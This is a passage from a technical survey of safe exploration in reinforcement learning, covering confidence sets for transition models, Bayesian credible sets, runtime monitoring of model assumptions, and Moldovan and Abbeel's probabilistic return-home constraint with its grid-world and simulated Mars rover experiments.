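An agent that computed its certified return set afresh each time could thus set out with a valid certificate and find, on arrival, that it could no longer certify the way back. The old return policy would still work, provided the true model was in the set when the agent chose it. The remedy is to discard a model for good once any confidence set has excluded it:

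$$C_t=C_{t-1}\cap B_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the confidence set computed from the data at step $t$. In the example, the agent keeps 0.637 as its lower bound and takes 0.866 as its upper bound.

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), the agent knows where each action leads but has to learn from noisy measurements how safe each place is. The paper replaces the Gaussian-process bounds of earlier methods with bounds that take less computation. It still intersects successive intervals so that the set of safe places cannot shrink.

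Intersecting the sets $B_t$ is sound only if the true model is in all of them at once. A radius with a fixed $\delta$ gives 99 per cent confidence at one visit count chosen in advance. If the agent intersected such sets after every visit, it would eventually exclude the true distribution of any action with a random outcome, because chance fluctuations at some point exceed any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$.

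The logarithm of $t$ in UCRL2's radius prevents this by allowing a smaller chance of error at each later step. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the true model lies outside the set at step $t$ with probability below $\delta/(15t^6)$. Over all steps, these bounds sum to less than $0.07\,\delta$. The agent's sample sizes also depend on past outcomes, which affect how often it tries an action. The proof accounts for this by bounding the chance of error for every possible number of visits and adding up the bounds.

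### An outcome that has never occurred

Even after a million attempts without tipping, the slope is not robustly reversible. The L1 set still includes distributions that give the ditch a probability of up to $d/2$, and $d$ is positive for every $n$. So, as with the total variation sets in the previous section, the agent can certify only the home state.

Jaksch and colleagues run into the same difficulty with an optimistic algorithm, UCRL2. If no policy can reach some state, UCRL2 still assigns that state the highest possible reward and a small positive probability of being reached from anywhere, so it fails to find the best policy. In a footnote, they suggest treating every transition not yet observed as impossible and adding rounds of exploration to correct mistakes. The regret then grows at the same rate as before, plus a large constant for the time when the assumed transitions are wrong.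 That is acceptable when every mistake loses a limited amount of reward, but an agent that wrongly assumes there is no ditch may fall in and be unable to get out.

A test for a single outcome gives a tighter bound than the L1 distance. If an outcome has probability $q$, then $n$ visits all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ visits without it, the agent can rule out, with error 0.01, every $q$ above roughly $4.6/n$. For 1,000 visits this bound is 0.0046, while the L1 set for ten next states still includes values up to 0.076. Positive values below the single-outcome bound remain plausible however large $n$ becomes.

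### A minimum transition probability

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) avoids this obstacle by assuming that the agent knows a number $\tau>0$ such that every transition has probability either zero or at least $\tau$. Every finite MDP has a smallest nonzero transition probability, so the assumption adds only that the agent knows a lower bound on it. The agent can then determine which next states are possible from a finite number of visits.

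Let $\tau=0.05$, with ten states and an error probability of 0.01. If a particular outcome is possible, $n$ visits all miss it with probability at most $0.95^n$. This is 0.0104 for $n=89$ and 0.0099 for $n=90$, so 90 visits are enough. An agent that uses the L1 set instead has to wait until the set no longer allows the outcome a probability of 0.05, which happens when $d/2<0.05$:

$$n>\frac{2\,(\ln 1022+\ln 100)}{0.1^2}\approx 2306.9.$$

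That takes 2,307 visits, about 26 times as many.

The gap widens as $\tau$ gets smaller, because the direct test needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\tau$ visits while the L1 count grows as $1/\tau^2$. For $\tau=0.01$, the direct test needs 459 visits and the L1 count is 57,674. The L1 inequality has to hold even for outcomes that occur half the time, whose observed frequencies fluctuate most, so it is no tighter for rare outcomes, whose frequencies fluctuate much less. Roderick and colleagues use L1 sets, and the number of samples in their main theorem also grows as $1/\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small.

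The comparison is somewhat unfair to the L1 set because that set covers all ten outcomes together. An agent that makes several direct tests has to divide the permitted error among them. The table gives the number of visits each action needs for an overall error of 0.01.

| What the agent wants to establish | Direct test | L1 radius |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether one named, unseen outcome of one action is impossible | 90 | 2,307 |
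| The same for all ten outcomes of that action | 135 | 2,307 |
| The same for four actions in each of ten states | 207 | 3,045 |

The L1 figures assume that the agent consults the radius once, at a visit count fixed in advance. With UCRL2's radius, which is valid at every step, each of the 40 state-action pairs needs about 323,000 visits if the agent tries them equally often. Much of this number comes from a simplification in the proof, and the unsimplified formula gives about 22,900.

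The direct test needs no correction for repeated checking, because it can go wrong only if the first 207 visits to some action all miss a possible outcome, and later checks do not make that more likely.

Once the agent has made these visits, it knows the supports and can find the robustly reversible states with an ordinary graph search. On the slope, 90 attempts without a fall are enough to rule out the ditch. The only remaining outcomes are getting home and staying put, so the slope is robustly reversible.

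But if the robot does tip over in 5 per cent of attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of landing in the ditch at least once in the 90 attempts, so collecting the data on the slope itself would be reckless. Roderick and colleagues' algorithm instead uses data from similar actions that the agent already knows to be safe.

### Bayesian beliefs and credible sets

An agent can also keep a belief about each next-state distribution, usually in the form of a Dirichlet distribution. This has one positive parameter $\alpha(s')$ for each next state, which works like a number of imaginary visits made before the real ones. If $n(s')$ of $n$ real visits led to $s'$, Bayes' rule replaces $\alpha(s')$ by $\alpha(s')+n(s')$, and the average probability of $s'$ under the updated belief, or posterior, is

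$$\frac{\alpha(s')+n(s')}{\sum_{x}\alpha(x)+n}.$$

The numerator is positive even when $n(s')=0$. If each of ten next states has a parameter of 1 and none of 90 visits led to a certain trap, the trap has an average posterior probability of 0.01, and the posterior probability that its true value exceeds 0.05 is only about 0.6 per cent. This resembles the result of the direct test. But the posterior probability that the trap is impossible is exactly zero, whatever the agent observes. In almost every model drawn from the posterior, every action can lead to the trap, so no policy that starts outside home returns there with probability one.

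A Bayesian agent can conclude that a transition is impossible only if it gives that hypothesis some probability from the start. Suppose it begins with even odds that falling into the trap is impossible, and assumes that if a fall is possible, its probability is at least 0.05 per visit. After 90 visits without a fall, the agent assigns a probability of at most 1 per cent to the hypothesis that a fall is possible. If it had started out 90 per cent sure that a fall was possible, that probability could still be as high as 8 per cent after the same data.

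A credible set is a set of models to which the posterior assigns probability at least $1-\delta$. A confidence set, by contrast, comes from a procedure that captures the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever model is true. For credible sets, this guarantee holds only on average over true models drawn from the agent's initial belief, or prior. For a particular true model, the probability can be as low as zero.

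In the Dirichlet example, the central 99 per cent credible interval for the trap's probability runs from about 0.00005 to 0.052. If the trap is impossible, such an interval always excludes the true value of zero. This error only makes the agent too cautious, but a prior can just as easily cause the opposite error. If the agent starts out 99.5 per cent sure that there is no trap, the models without one already form a 99 per cent credible set before the first visit. A confidence set built without data would have to include models with the trap. The prior spares the Bayesian agent 90 dangerous attempts if it is well founded, but otherwise the agent may enter the trap on its first attempt.

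### When the true model is outside the set

A return policy that works in every plausible model can still fail in the real environment if the true model is not among them. The monotonicity argument does not rule this out, because it compares sets and does not involve the true model. The certified return set keeps growing even after the true model has been excluded, and the error is permanent because intersection never restores an excluded model.

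If the assumptions behind the confidence set are correct, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. If an assumption is false, that limit may not hold. For example, if the agent assumes $\tau=0.05$ but the trap has probability 0.01, the agent has a 0.40 probability of not encountering the trap in 90 visits and wrongly concluding that it is impossible.

Transition probabilities may also change as a machine wears out. For environments that change a limited number of times, Jaksch and colleagues describe a version of UCRL2 that restarts at intervals and discards everything it learned before. An agent that reset its plausible set this way would also have to give up its certificates.

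In Ni and Lai's experiments, a small amount of tampering was enough to make confidence sets miss the truth. Their learner compares one trajectory per episode with a fixed reference over 6,000 episodes, and an adversary reverses some of the answers. One method assumes no tampering when it builds its confidence set for the rewards. When the learner also had to estimate the transitions and the adversary could reverse 60 answers, or 1 per cent, the confidence sets failed to contain the truth throughout the run in all ten trials. The tampering affected the rewards and not the transition data, but a false assumption about transitions can invalidate a confidence set in the same way. Low regret doesn't show that a set is valid, since this method sometimes had lower regret than the methods with valid sets because its set was smaller.

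The data can reveal some errors in the confidence sets. If the intersection of successive sets is empty, at least one of them must have missed the true model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) develops a more sensitive check that runs while the agent acts. A program bets against the plausible set, starting with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it assigns a payoff to every possible next state so that the average payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. It then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurs. The program raises an alarm if its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the environment stays within the set, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the run.

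In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells. According to the model, a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but an unmodelled wind raises the true probability to 0.95. A bet that pays 1.1 if the step succeeds and 0.4 if it fails has an average payoff of at most $0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995$ under the model, so it is allowed. With the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step. If the agent keeps stepping right, the wealth passes 20, the alarm level for $\alpha=0.05$, after about 67 steps.

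Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so the program has to learn it. It learns much faster if it can combine evidence from different places. When the agent mostly moved left along a line of 13 cells, a monitor that estimated every transition separately took about 2,100 steps to raise the alarm. One that used the cells' coordinates, and so could learn that the wind was the same everywhere, took about 350. An ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, took 130.

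Kurečka and colleagues also tested monitors without such information on about 210,000 runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their own method failed to raise an alarm within 10,000 steps in 5 per cent of these runs, and two older designs failed in 16 and 21 per cent. The design that estimates each transition separately does badly unless the agent keeps revisiting the same states. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence about the parts of the environment that the agent has seldom or never visited.

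The monitor tests the assumption on which the rectangular guarantee depends. Like the recursion, it allows the transition distribution to be a different member of the set at every step. It raises an alarm immediately if an outcome occurs that every model in the set rules out. But if the agent has wrongly ruled out falling into a ditch, the alarm comes only once the robot is in it. Monitoring is more useful for errors that first show up in ordinary moves, such as a wind that pushes the robot off course long before it reaches the edge.

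## Return with a chosen probability under a Bayesian belief, 2012

An exploring agent needs to gather information while remaining able to get home. The worst-case method of 2005 optimises a single objective, and Moldovan and Abbeel saw no way to use it to enforce return as a constraint while the agent maximised something else. Their 2012 paper proposes a constraint in which the user chooses a minimum probability of getting home, and the agent may follow any exploration plan that meets this minimum under its belief over transition models.

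### The definition

The agent leaves the home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At the recall time $T$ someone calls it back, for example because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that}\quad \mathbb E_{P\sim\beta}\;\mathbb E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\,R_{S_T}(\pi_r,P)\,\big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

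Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $R_{S_T}(\pi_r,P)$ is the probability that the return policy reaches home from there if $P$ is the true model. The inner expectation averages this probability over the agent's possible states at recall, since both the trip and the recall time are random. The outer expectation averages over models $P$ drawn from the belief $\beta$. The safety level $\delta$ is a probability of success, so it should be close to one, unlike the $\delta$ of the previous section, which was a probability of error and should be small.

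The return policy $\pi_r$ is chosen before either average is taken, so the same policy has to serve for every model and every place of recall. In Moldovan and Abbeel's notation, a policy depends only on the current state. The return policy in this formula therefore cannot depend on what the agent learned on the way out, unless the state records it.

For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall has the same probability, $1-\gamma$, of occurring at each step. The agent then takes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average before the recall, or 99 steps if $\gamma=0.99$. The probability of a recall at step $t$ is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which has the same form as a discount, so standard planning methods apply. A fixed recall time would also work.

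Moldovan and Abbeel informally explain the definition as a guarantee that the agent can return with probability $\delta$ whenever the experiment stops. The formula gives a weaker guarantee because it averages over recall times. Suppose an agent following an outbound policy can return with certainty for 299 steps but always enters a trap at step 300. With $\gamma=0.99$, the probability of a recall before step 300 is about 0.951, so the policy is 0.95-safe even though the agent is certain to be destroyed if it isn't recalled in time.

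### What certainty would require

Moldovan and Abbeel reject the requirement that return be certain because, in most environments, some very unlikely sequence of events can break the system. A gust might bring down a helicopter on any flight, so a helicopter allowed to fly only if a safe landing were guaranteed would never take off.

At $\delta=1$, the average allows failure only in cases that together have probability zero. Since the recall can come at any step, a single return policy would have to reach home with certainty from every state the outbound policy might visit, in every model in which it might visit that state. If the belief contains finitely many models, this is robust reversibility with respect to the models that could have brought the agent to that state.

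Many ordinary beliefs make safe exploration at level 1 impossible from the start. Under the Dirichlet beliefs of the previous section, every action might lead to any trap. Safe exploration at level 1 was also impossible in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation of Martian terrain, where the heights had Gaussian uncertainty.

### What an average can hide

At $\delta=0.98$, a policy can meet the requirement even if return is impossible in a model to which the belief assigns 2 per cent probability. If return is certain in all the other models, the average probability of return is $0.98\times1+0.02\times0=0.98$.

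More generally, let $r_P$ be the agent's overall probability of getting home if $P$ is the true model. If the average is at least $\delta$, then

$$r_P\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\delta}{\beta(P)},$$

because the worst case for $P$ is that it accounts for all of the permitted failure. With $\delta=0.98$, a model with half the belief has a return probability of at least 0.96. For a model with a tenth of the belief, the bound is 0.8, and at 2 per cent it reaches zero. To ensure a return probability of 0.98 in each of ten equally likely models, the user would have to set $\delta$ to 0.998. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, use this bound to show that averages and worst cases still agree when policies can only come arbitrarily close to probability one.

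When the required average probability $\delta$ of getting home is below one, raising it can make the worst case worse. In a card game from the same paper, a deck holds two cards of one kind and one of the other. The player sees one card, drawn at random, and must then name the kind with two copies. A correct answer counts as getting home. If she always names the kind she has just seen, she is right with probability 2/3, whichever deck it is. Suppose she believes with probability 3/4 that kind 2 is the duplicated one. Seeing a card of kind 1 lowers this probability only to 3/5, so on average she does best to ignore the card and always name kind 2. She is then right with probability 3/4 on average, but never if kind 1 is the duplicated one. At $\delta=2/3$ she may follow the card, but at $\delta=3/4$ she must always name kind 2.

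Bordais and Raskin also prove an exact relation between the two standards for a finite set of models. Each belief has a best average return probability that any policy can achieve, and the lowest of these values over all beliefs is the guaranteed return probability $G$. In the card game, $G$ is 2/3, which is the best average under an even belief. They also show that moving a belief by a total variation distance of $\eta$ changes the best average by at most $\eta$. This limits how much a wrong belief can affect the average, but the limit can be large. If an agent gives the true model a probability of 2 per cent when it deserves 50, its belief is off by 0.48.

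The safety level also combines two kinds of failure. A return probability of 0.98 could mean that under every model each trip has an independent 2 per cent chance of an accident, or that return is certain in 98 per cent of the belief and impossible in the rest. For a single trip, the definition treats these alike. Over fifty trips, the robot survives with probability $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$ in the first case and 0.98 in the second, because one successful trip rules out the models in which return is impossible. If a user instead sends fifty robots into the same terrain at once, the first case leads to the loss of one robot on average, while the second carries a 2 per cent chance of losing all fifty.

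Other criteria keep the probability of return within each model separate from the belief over models. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which maximises the performance that a policy reaches in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the belief. For example, a user could require a return probability of at least 0.9 in models that make up 95 per cent of the belief. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn intervals for the transition probabilities of several sample environments. They use these intervals to bound the risk that a policy falls below a stated performance level in an unseen environment.

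### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel defend their definition by showing that three more obvious ones give wrong answers.

The paper gives a counterexample to the approach of listing safe states and actions and forbidding the rest. The model is fully known. The only action at home leads to a middle state with probability 0.8 and to a trap with probability 0.2. From the middle state, the agent can go home, move to a harmless side state and back, or gamble. A gamble leaves it in the middle state with probability 0.9 and sends it to the trap with probability 0.1. If the agent keeps moving between the middle and side states, it can return home with probability 0.8 whenever the recall comes after the first move. If it gambles at every step, it is certain to end in the trap. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives about 0.80 for moving back and forth and 0.08 for gambling.

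No list can express the difference, because it depends on how many times the agent gambles. If the agent gambles $n$ times and then shuttles, its probability of return at any later recall is $0.8\times0.9^n$, which is 0.525 for four gambles and 0.472 for five. At a safety level of 0.5, four gambles are therefore acceptable but five are not. A list that permits gambling would allow the fifth, and one that forbids it would rule out the first four.

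The next candidate requires only a probability of at least $\delta$ that the true model has some policy that is certain to return. The two-door room is the counterexample because it meets this condition at every safety level.

One could also replace the belief with the average transition model and require safety under that model. This fails for the same reason as in the second-try room. In the counterexample, a policy that repeats one action is safe only under the average model.

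Let $q$ be the unknown probability that an attempt to get home succeeds. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is $\mathbb E[(1-q)^n]$. The average model treats each attempt as a new draw of $q$, which gives $(1-\mathbb E[q])^n$. This failure probability is never higher than the first, so the average model tends to overstate the chance of return.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the way home is a bridge of ten planks, which are either all sound or all rotten with equal probability, and a rotten plank drops the agent into a trap. The agent gets across with probability 1/2, but under the average model that probability is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

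If the environment drew a new model at every step, the average model would describe it exactly, and ordinary planning would find the best policy. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats this case separately from the one where the model stays fixed. For the fixed case, it cites a 2007 proof by Le Tallec that maximising average reward is NP-hard, even with only two candidate models.

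### Formulations from 2011

A workshop version of the paper from 2011 has neither a recall time nor a separate return policy. In it, Moldovan and Abbeel propose three meanings of safety for different applications:

- The agent stays in the part of the environment from which it can get back. Their example is a crawling robot that searches an earthquake site and must not get stuck in rubble.
- The expected reward stays above a minimum during exploration. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings still has to cover its expenses.
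- The agent stays within a set of states that an expert has declared safe. Experienced pilots can specify the speeds and angles from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down.

All three have the same mathematical form, called "policy coupling". The agent chooses one policy and evaluates it under two different distributions over transitions and rewards. It maximises exploration under the first, while safety under the second must reach a given bound. When the transition probabilities are known, this problem is a linear program and can be solved efficiently, but when they are uncertain it is NP-hard, even if the rewards are known.

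For their 2011 experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel called a move safe if, based only on the known part of the map, some policy was guaranteed to return the agent to where it had been. They set the safety bound to 1. This is close to certifying reversible actions one at a time, and it suited a simulated landscape in which every move either always works or never does. The 2012 definition applies to whole policies and allows a chance of failure. The paper mainly formulates safety as the ability to return, but it still offers a minimum reward and a limit on the probability of leaving a given safe set as optional constraints.

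### Why deciding safety is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove in 2012 that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof translates a logical puzzle called 3SAT into a journey home. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, and the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies every clause. For example,

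$$(u\lor v\lor w)\;\land\;(\lnot u\lor v\lor\lnot w)\;\land\;(\lnot u\lor\lnot v\lor w),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not".

The journey has a home state $D$ and a far state $S$. The agent can always go from $D$ to $S$. The way back passes through one row of states for each clause, and each row has one state for each of the clause's three alternatives. From $S$ the agent can enter any state of the first row, from there any state of the second row, and so on until the last row, which leads to $D$. The agent can leave a state in a row only if that state's alternative is true. Otherwise it stays there forever. The agent does not know the truth values, and under its belief all eight assignments are equally likely.

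Suppose the outbound policy goes from $D$ to $S$ and waits for the recall. To get home, the agent must then pick one state per row, and every pick must be true. In the example it can pick $v$, $v$ and $w$, which works in the quarter of the models where $v$ and $w$ are both true. No return policy succeeds in more models, although five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula and so allow some way home.

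With $n$ variables, there are two possibilities:

1. Some assignment satisfies the formula. A return policy that picks only alternatives true under this assignment gets home at least in that model, so the average return probability is at least $2^{-n}$.
2. No assignment satisfies the formula. Then every model blocks every route, and the return probability is zero.

A fast method for deciding whether this outbound policy is $2^{-n}$-safe would therefore solve 3SAT.

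The construction shows only that checking a given outbound policy is hard. A safe policy always exists, because Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent stay put in any state, and an agent that never leaves $D$ is always safe. Deciding whether a safe policy exists becomes equally hard if the agent cannot stay at $D$ and the recall comes only after the first move, which must then be to $S$. The proof also uses a very small safety level, about one in a billion for 30 variables, so it does not show that rough estimates are hard to obtain at a level such as 0.98.

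Bordais and Raskin show that even with only two models, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best average probability of reaching a target unless P = NP. For any fixed number of models, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability one.

The average model fails completely on these journeys. In it, each attempt to leave a state that belongs to a row succeeds with probability 1/2, whatever happened before, so an agent that keeps trying appears certain to get home. Each clause in the example excludes one of the eight assignments. If we add the other five clauses that can be made from $u$, $v$ and $w$ or their negations, the eight clauses together exclude every assignment, and the true return probability is zero, while the average model still gives one.

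### Learning about an action before trying it

The belief in this construction is correlated across states, since one variable decides whether the agent can leave several of them. Most earlier work assumed that the uncertainty about each transition is independent of the others, because this makes computation easier. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that correlations are usually necessary for safe exploration, since the agent has to learn about an action before taking it.

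Suppose a robot could descend a distant slope but could climb back up only if the ground there is firm. It believes the ground is firm with probability 0.9, which is below its safety level of 0.98. If it descends, it expects to be at the foot of the slope when the recall comes. If its belief treats every place independently, nothing it does elsewhere changes the 0.9, because Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by the probability of the observations, and the probability of observations made elsewhere doesn't depend on the ground at the slope. The robot could get the evidence it needs only by going to the slope, which it may not do without that evidence.

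Now suppose the robot knows that the ground is the same everywhere. Near home there is a bank where a slide does no harm. On firm ground the robot always climbs it, and on loose ground it slides back half the time. After $k$ successful climbs, the probability of firm ground is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times 2^{-k}}.$$

This is 0.973 after two climbs and 0.986 after three, so three harmless climbs make the distant slope acceptable.

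The inference depends on the assumed correlation being correct. If the soil changes halfway up the hill, the three climbs provide no evidence about the distant slope, and the robot goes down with unwarranted confidence. The robot doesn't need the correlation when its initial belief already meets the safety level, or when it can inspect the slope from a distance.

Correlation also makes the problem computationally harder. If every state in the 3SAT construction had its own independent variable, all return routes would be equally good and no search would be needed. The difficulty arises because some combinations of choices support one another while others conflict. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off for worst-case planning without rectangular uncertainty sets.

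## A computable lower bound and its test on Martian terrain, 2012

Checking whether an outbound policy is $\delta$-safe is NP-hard. Planning with the average transition model is easy, but it can greatly overstate the chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average model and subtract a penalty for every action whose outcome probabilities are uncertain. The corrected figure never exceeds the average return probability under the belief, so any policy whose corrected figure reaches the safety level is $\delta$-safe. This method is quick to compute, but it rejects some policies that are in fact safe.

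### The penalty

Take a fixed return policy $\pi$ that chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Let $p$ be the average model and $w(s)$ the return probability $R_s(\pi,P)$ averaged over the belief $\beta$. In any single model, the return probability from a state other than home is

$$R_s(\pi,P)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,R_{s'}(\pi,P).$$

If we write $P$ as $p+(P-p)$ and average over the belief, we get

$$w(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,w(s')+c(s,a),$$

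$$c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_\beta\big[(P(s,a,s')-p(s,a,s'))\,R_{s'}(\pi,P)\big].$$

Without $c$, this would be the ordinary equation for return in the average model, so $c$ is what the average model leaves out. It is negative when the agent is most likely to land in a state in the models where that state is bad to be in. A blocked path is an example, because the agent fails to get through in the same models where trying again is useless.

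Computing $c$ would require the return probability in every model, which is the hard part of the problem. But a return probability lies between 0 and 1. The product $(P-p)R$ is therefore at least zero when $P\ge p$, and at least $P-p$ when $P<p$. This gives

$$c(s,a)\;\ge\;\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E_\beta\big[\min(0,\,P(s,a,s')-p(s,a,s'))\big].$$

The penalty $\sigma$ does not depend on the policy, so a planner can compute it in advance for every state and action. It equals minus the average total variation distance between $P$ and $p$. If an action has the same outcome probabilities under every model, the penalty is zero, however random the outcome.

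Substituting the equation for $w$ into itself $n$ times gives $w(s)$ as the sum of three terms: the probability of reaching home within $n$ steps in the average model, the expected sum of the corrections $c$ along the way, and a remainder for the cases in which the agent is still away. The remainder is an average of return probabilities, so it cannot be negative. Dropping it and replacing each $c$ by $\sigma$ can therefore only lower the total. The resulting bound holds for every $n$, so it also holds in the limit, where the average return probability is at least the return probability in the average model plus the expected total of the penalties $\sigma$.

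### An unseen square on the way back

In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, the agent can move east, but it must then return through a square whose height it has not seen. Five heights are equally likely, and one would block its return, so the true return probability is 0.8.

We can treat the way back as a single uncertain move. Every attempt succeeds if the way is open and leaves the agent where it is if the way is blocked. In the average model, each attempt instead succeeds with probability 0.8, regardless of earlier failures. Return therefore appears certain, because the agent can retry forever.

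The table shows how the two possibilities differ from the average model.

| Outcome of an attempt | Way open (probability 0.8) | Way blocked (probability 0.2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Getting through | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Staying put | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The penalty counts only the negative entries:

$$\sigma=0.8\times(-0.2)+0.2\times(-0.8)=-0.32.$$

In the average model, the agent needs $1/0.8=1.25$ attempts on average, so the bound is $1-1.25\times0.32=0.6$.

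The exact correction $c$ is only −0.16 per attempt, which gives the true value of 0.8. The bound is lower because it allows for return probabilities that cannot occur. When the way is open, the agent gets through more often than in the average model and stays put less often. This helps the agent, but $\sigma$ counts it as a possible loss, as if home might have a lower return probability than the square in front of it.

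More generally, if the way is open with probability $q$, the bound is $2q-1$, which counts the probability of failure twice. At a safety level of 0.98, the agent accepts such a route only if $q$ is at least 0.99. In this grid world, the agent moved east at safety levels up to 0.6, although the true return probability justified levels up to 0.8.

The bound gets worse as the number of uncertain moves grows. If the way back crosses five unseen squares, each open with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the true return probability is about 0.59 but the bound is zero. If the five squares are either all open or all blocked, the true probability rises to 0.9, but the bound remains zero because $\sigma$ is computed separately for each action. On the 3SAT journeys of the previous section, where $q$ is 1/2 in every row, a single row reduces the bound to zero, whether or not the formula has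 a solution.

Correlations can still help through learning, because evidence from one place can reduce the penalty for similar places the agent has not yet visited.

### Planning in two steps

An outbound policy also passes through uncertain transitions, so the planner applies the bound to the way out as well as the way back.

1. Find the return policy. In the average model, give the agent a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty $\sigma$ for each action before that. Let $v(s)$ be the highest expected total from state $s$.
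2. Find the exploration policy. Maximise the expected reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb E^{p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)\,v(S_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\big]\;\ge\;\delta.$$

The term with $v$ bounds the agent's chance of returning from wherever it is when recalled. The term with $\sigma$ penalizes uncertain moves on the way out. The planner can solve for the return policy first because that policy affects only the constraint, and a single return policy maximizes $v$ in every state.

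The first step is an ordinary MDP problem. The second is a linear program, whose variables are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Its solution usually randomises between actions, which sometimes made the agent wander without exploring much. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take whichever of the proposed actions has the highest value in the safety constraint. This still satisfies the constraint, because the highest value is at least their average.

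After each action, the agent updates its belief and solves both problems again. It stops when no exploration bonus remains. The method works with any exploration algorithm that uses such bonuses. For the grid worlds, Moldovan and Abbeel adapted an algorithm called R-max, giving each move a bonus proportional to the number of unseen squares it would reveal.

### Random grid worlds

Every square in these worlds has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any distance but can climb only one level at a time, so it can easily drop into a pit and be unable to leave. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the surrounding squares.

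Moldovan and Abbeel generated random worlds with sides of 10, 20, 30 and 40 squares and turned varying fractions of the squares into walls. They ran 1,000 experiments at the smallest size and 500, 100 and 20 at the next three. They compared the adapted R-max explorer, with and without the safety constraint, to the original R-max and another bonus-based method. The constrained explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares.

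In one example, the constrained agent at first refused to move south-east because it knew of no way back. After seeing more of the map, it found one and accepted the move. The unconstrained agent made the move immediately. Its second move was in fact safe, but the third left it stuck.

### A simulated rover on Mars

The second experiment used a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 20-metre squares. The simulated rover had the limits of the Mars Science Laboratory, which can stand on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees without slipping. It could therefore descend up to 20 metres between adjacent squares but climb only about 1.75 metres.

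The rover's initial belief came from orbital height measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The rover could also measure heights from a distance, with a typical error of about 2 cm at 20 metres and 10 cm at 100 metres. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The discount was 0.999, so each plan allowed for an average of 999 steps before the recall. Moldovan and Abbeel measured learning by the reduction in entropy, which quantifies the rover's total uncertainty about the heights.

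| Exploration method | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Average model without penalty, level 0.98 | as poor as unconstrained | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| Unconstrained | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could then learn only what it could measure from inside. The constrained rover could still reach more ground, so it learned more even at the strictest of the three levels. At level 0.70, it learned about eleven times as much as the unconstrained rover.

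The constraint without the penalty probably failed because under the average model the rover can retry forever, so even a crater wall that it can almost certainly never climb appears climbable.

Among the constrained runs, the rover learned most at the least cautious level, 0.70. A level of zero is the same as no constraint, so the trend must reverse somewhere between 0.70 and zero, a range the experiment did not cover. The levels apply to the bound, not to the true return probability. If the bound doubles the probability of failure here too, a level of 0.70 corresponds to a true return probability of about 0.85.

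Safe planning took about three to seven times as long as unconstrained planning. That is slow for a simulation of 15,000 steps, but not for a rover that needs about 15 minutes to cross one square.

The experiment shows that the penalty can prevent a serious planning error when the belief describes the terrain well. It provides less evidence about how often a real rover would return. Moldovan and Abbeel report one entropy figure per setting, all from a single site, but not how often the rover could still have reached its starting point. In their model, slope alone determines whether a move succeeds. Jiang, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments*, point out that the rover Spirit got trapped on ground that looked harmless but had weak layers underneath. A test based on slope alone cannot show how a planner handles that danger.

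### Risk that accumulates over many plans

The constraint limits the risk of one plan, but the agent makes a new plan after every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which later ran its own Mars experiment, describes the guarantee as one that holds "at every time step". It does not limit the total risk. If each of 35 independent decisions carried a 2 per cent risk of no return, the chance of avoiding failure throughout would be

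$$0.98^{35}\approx0.49.$$

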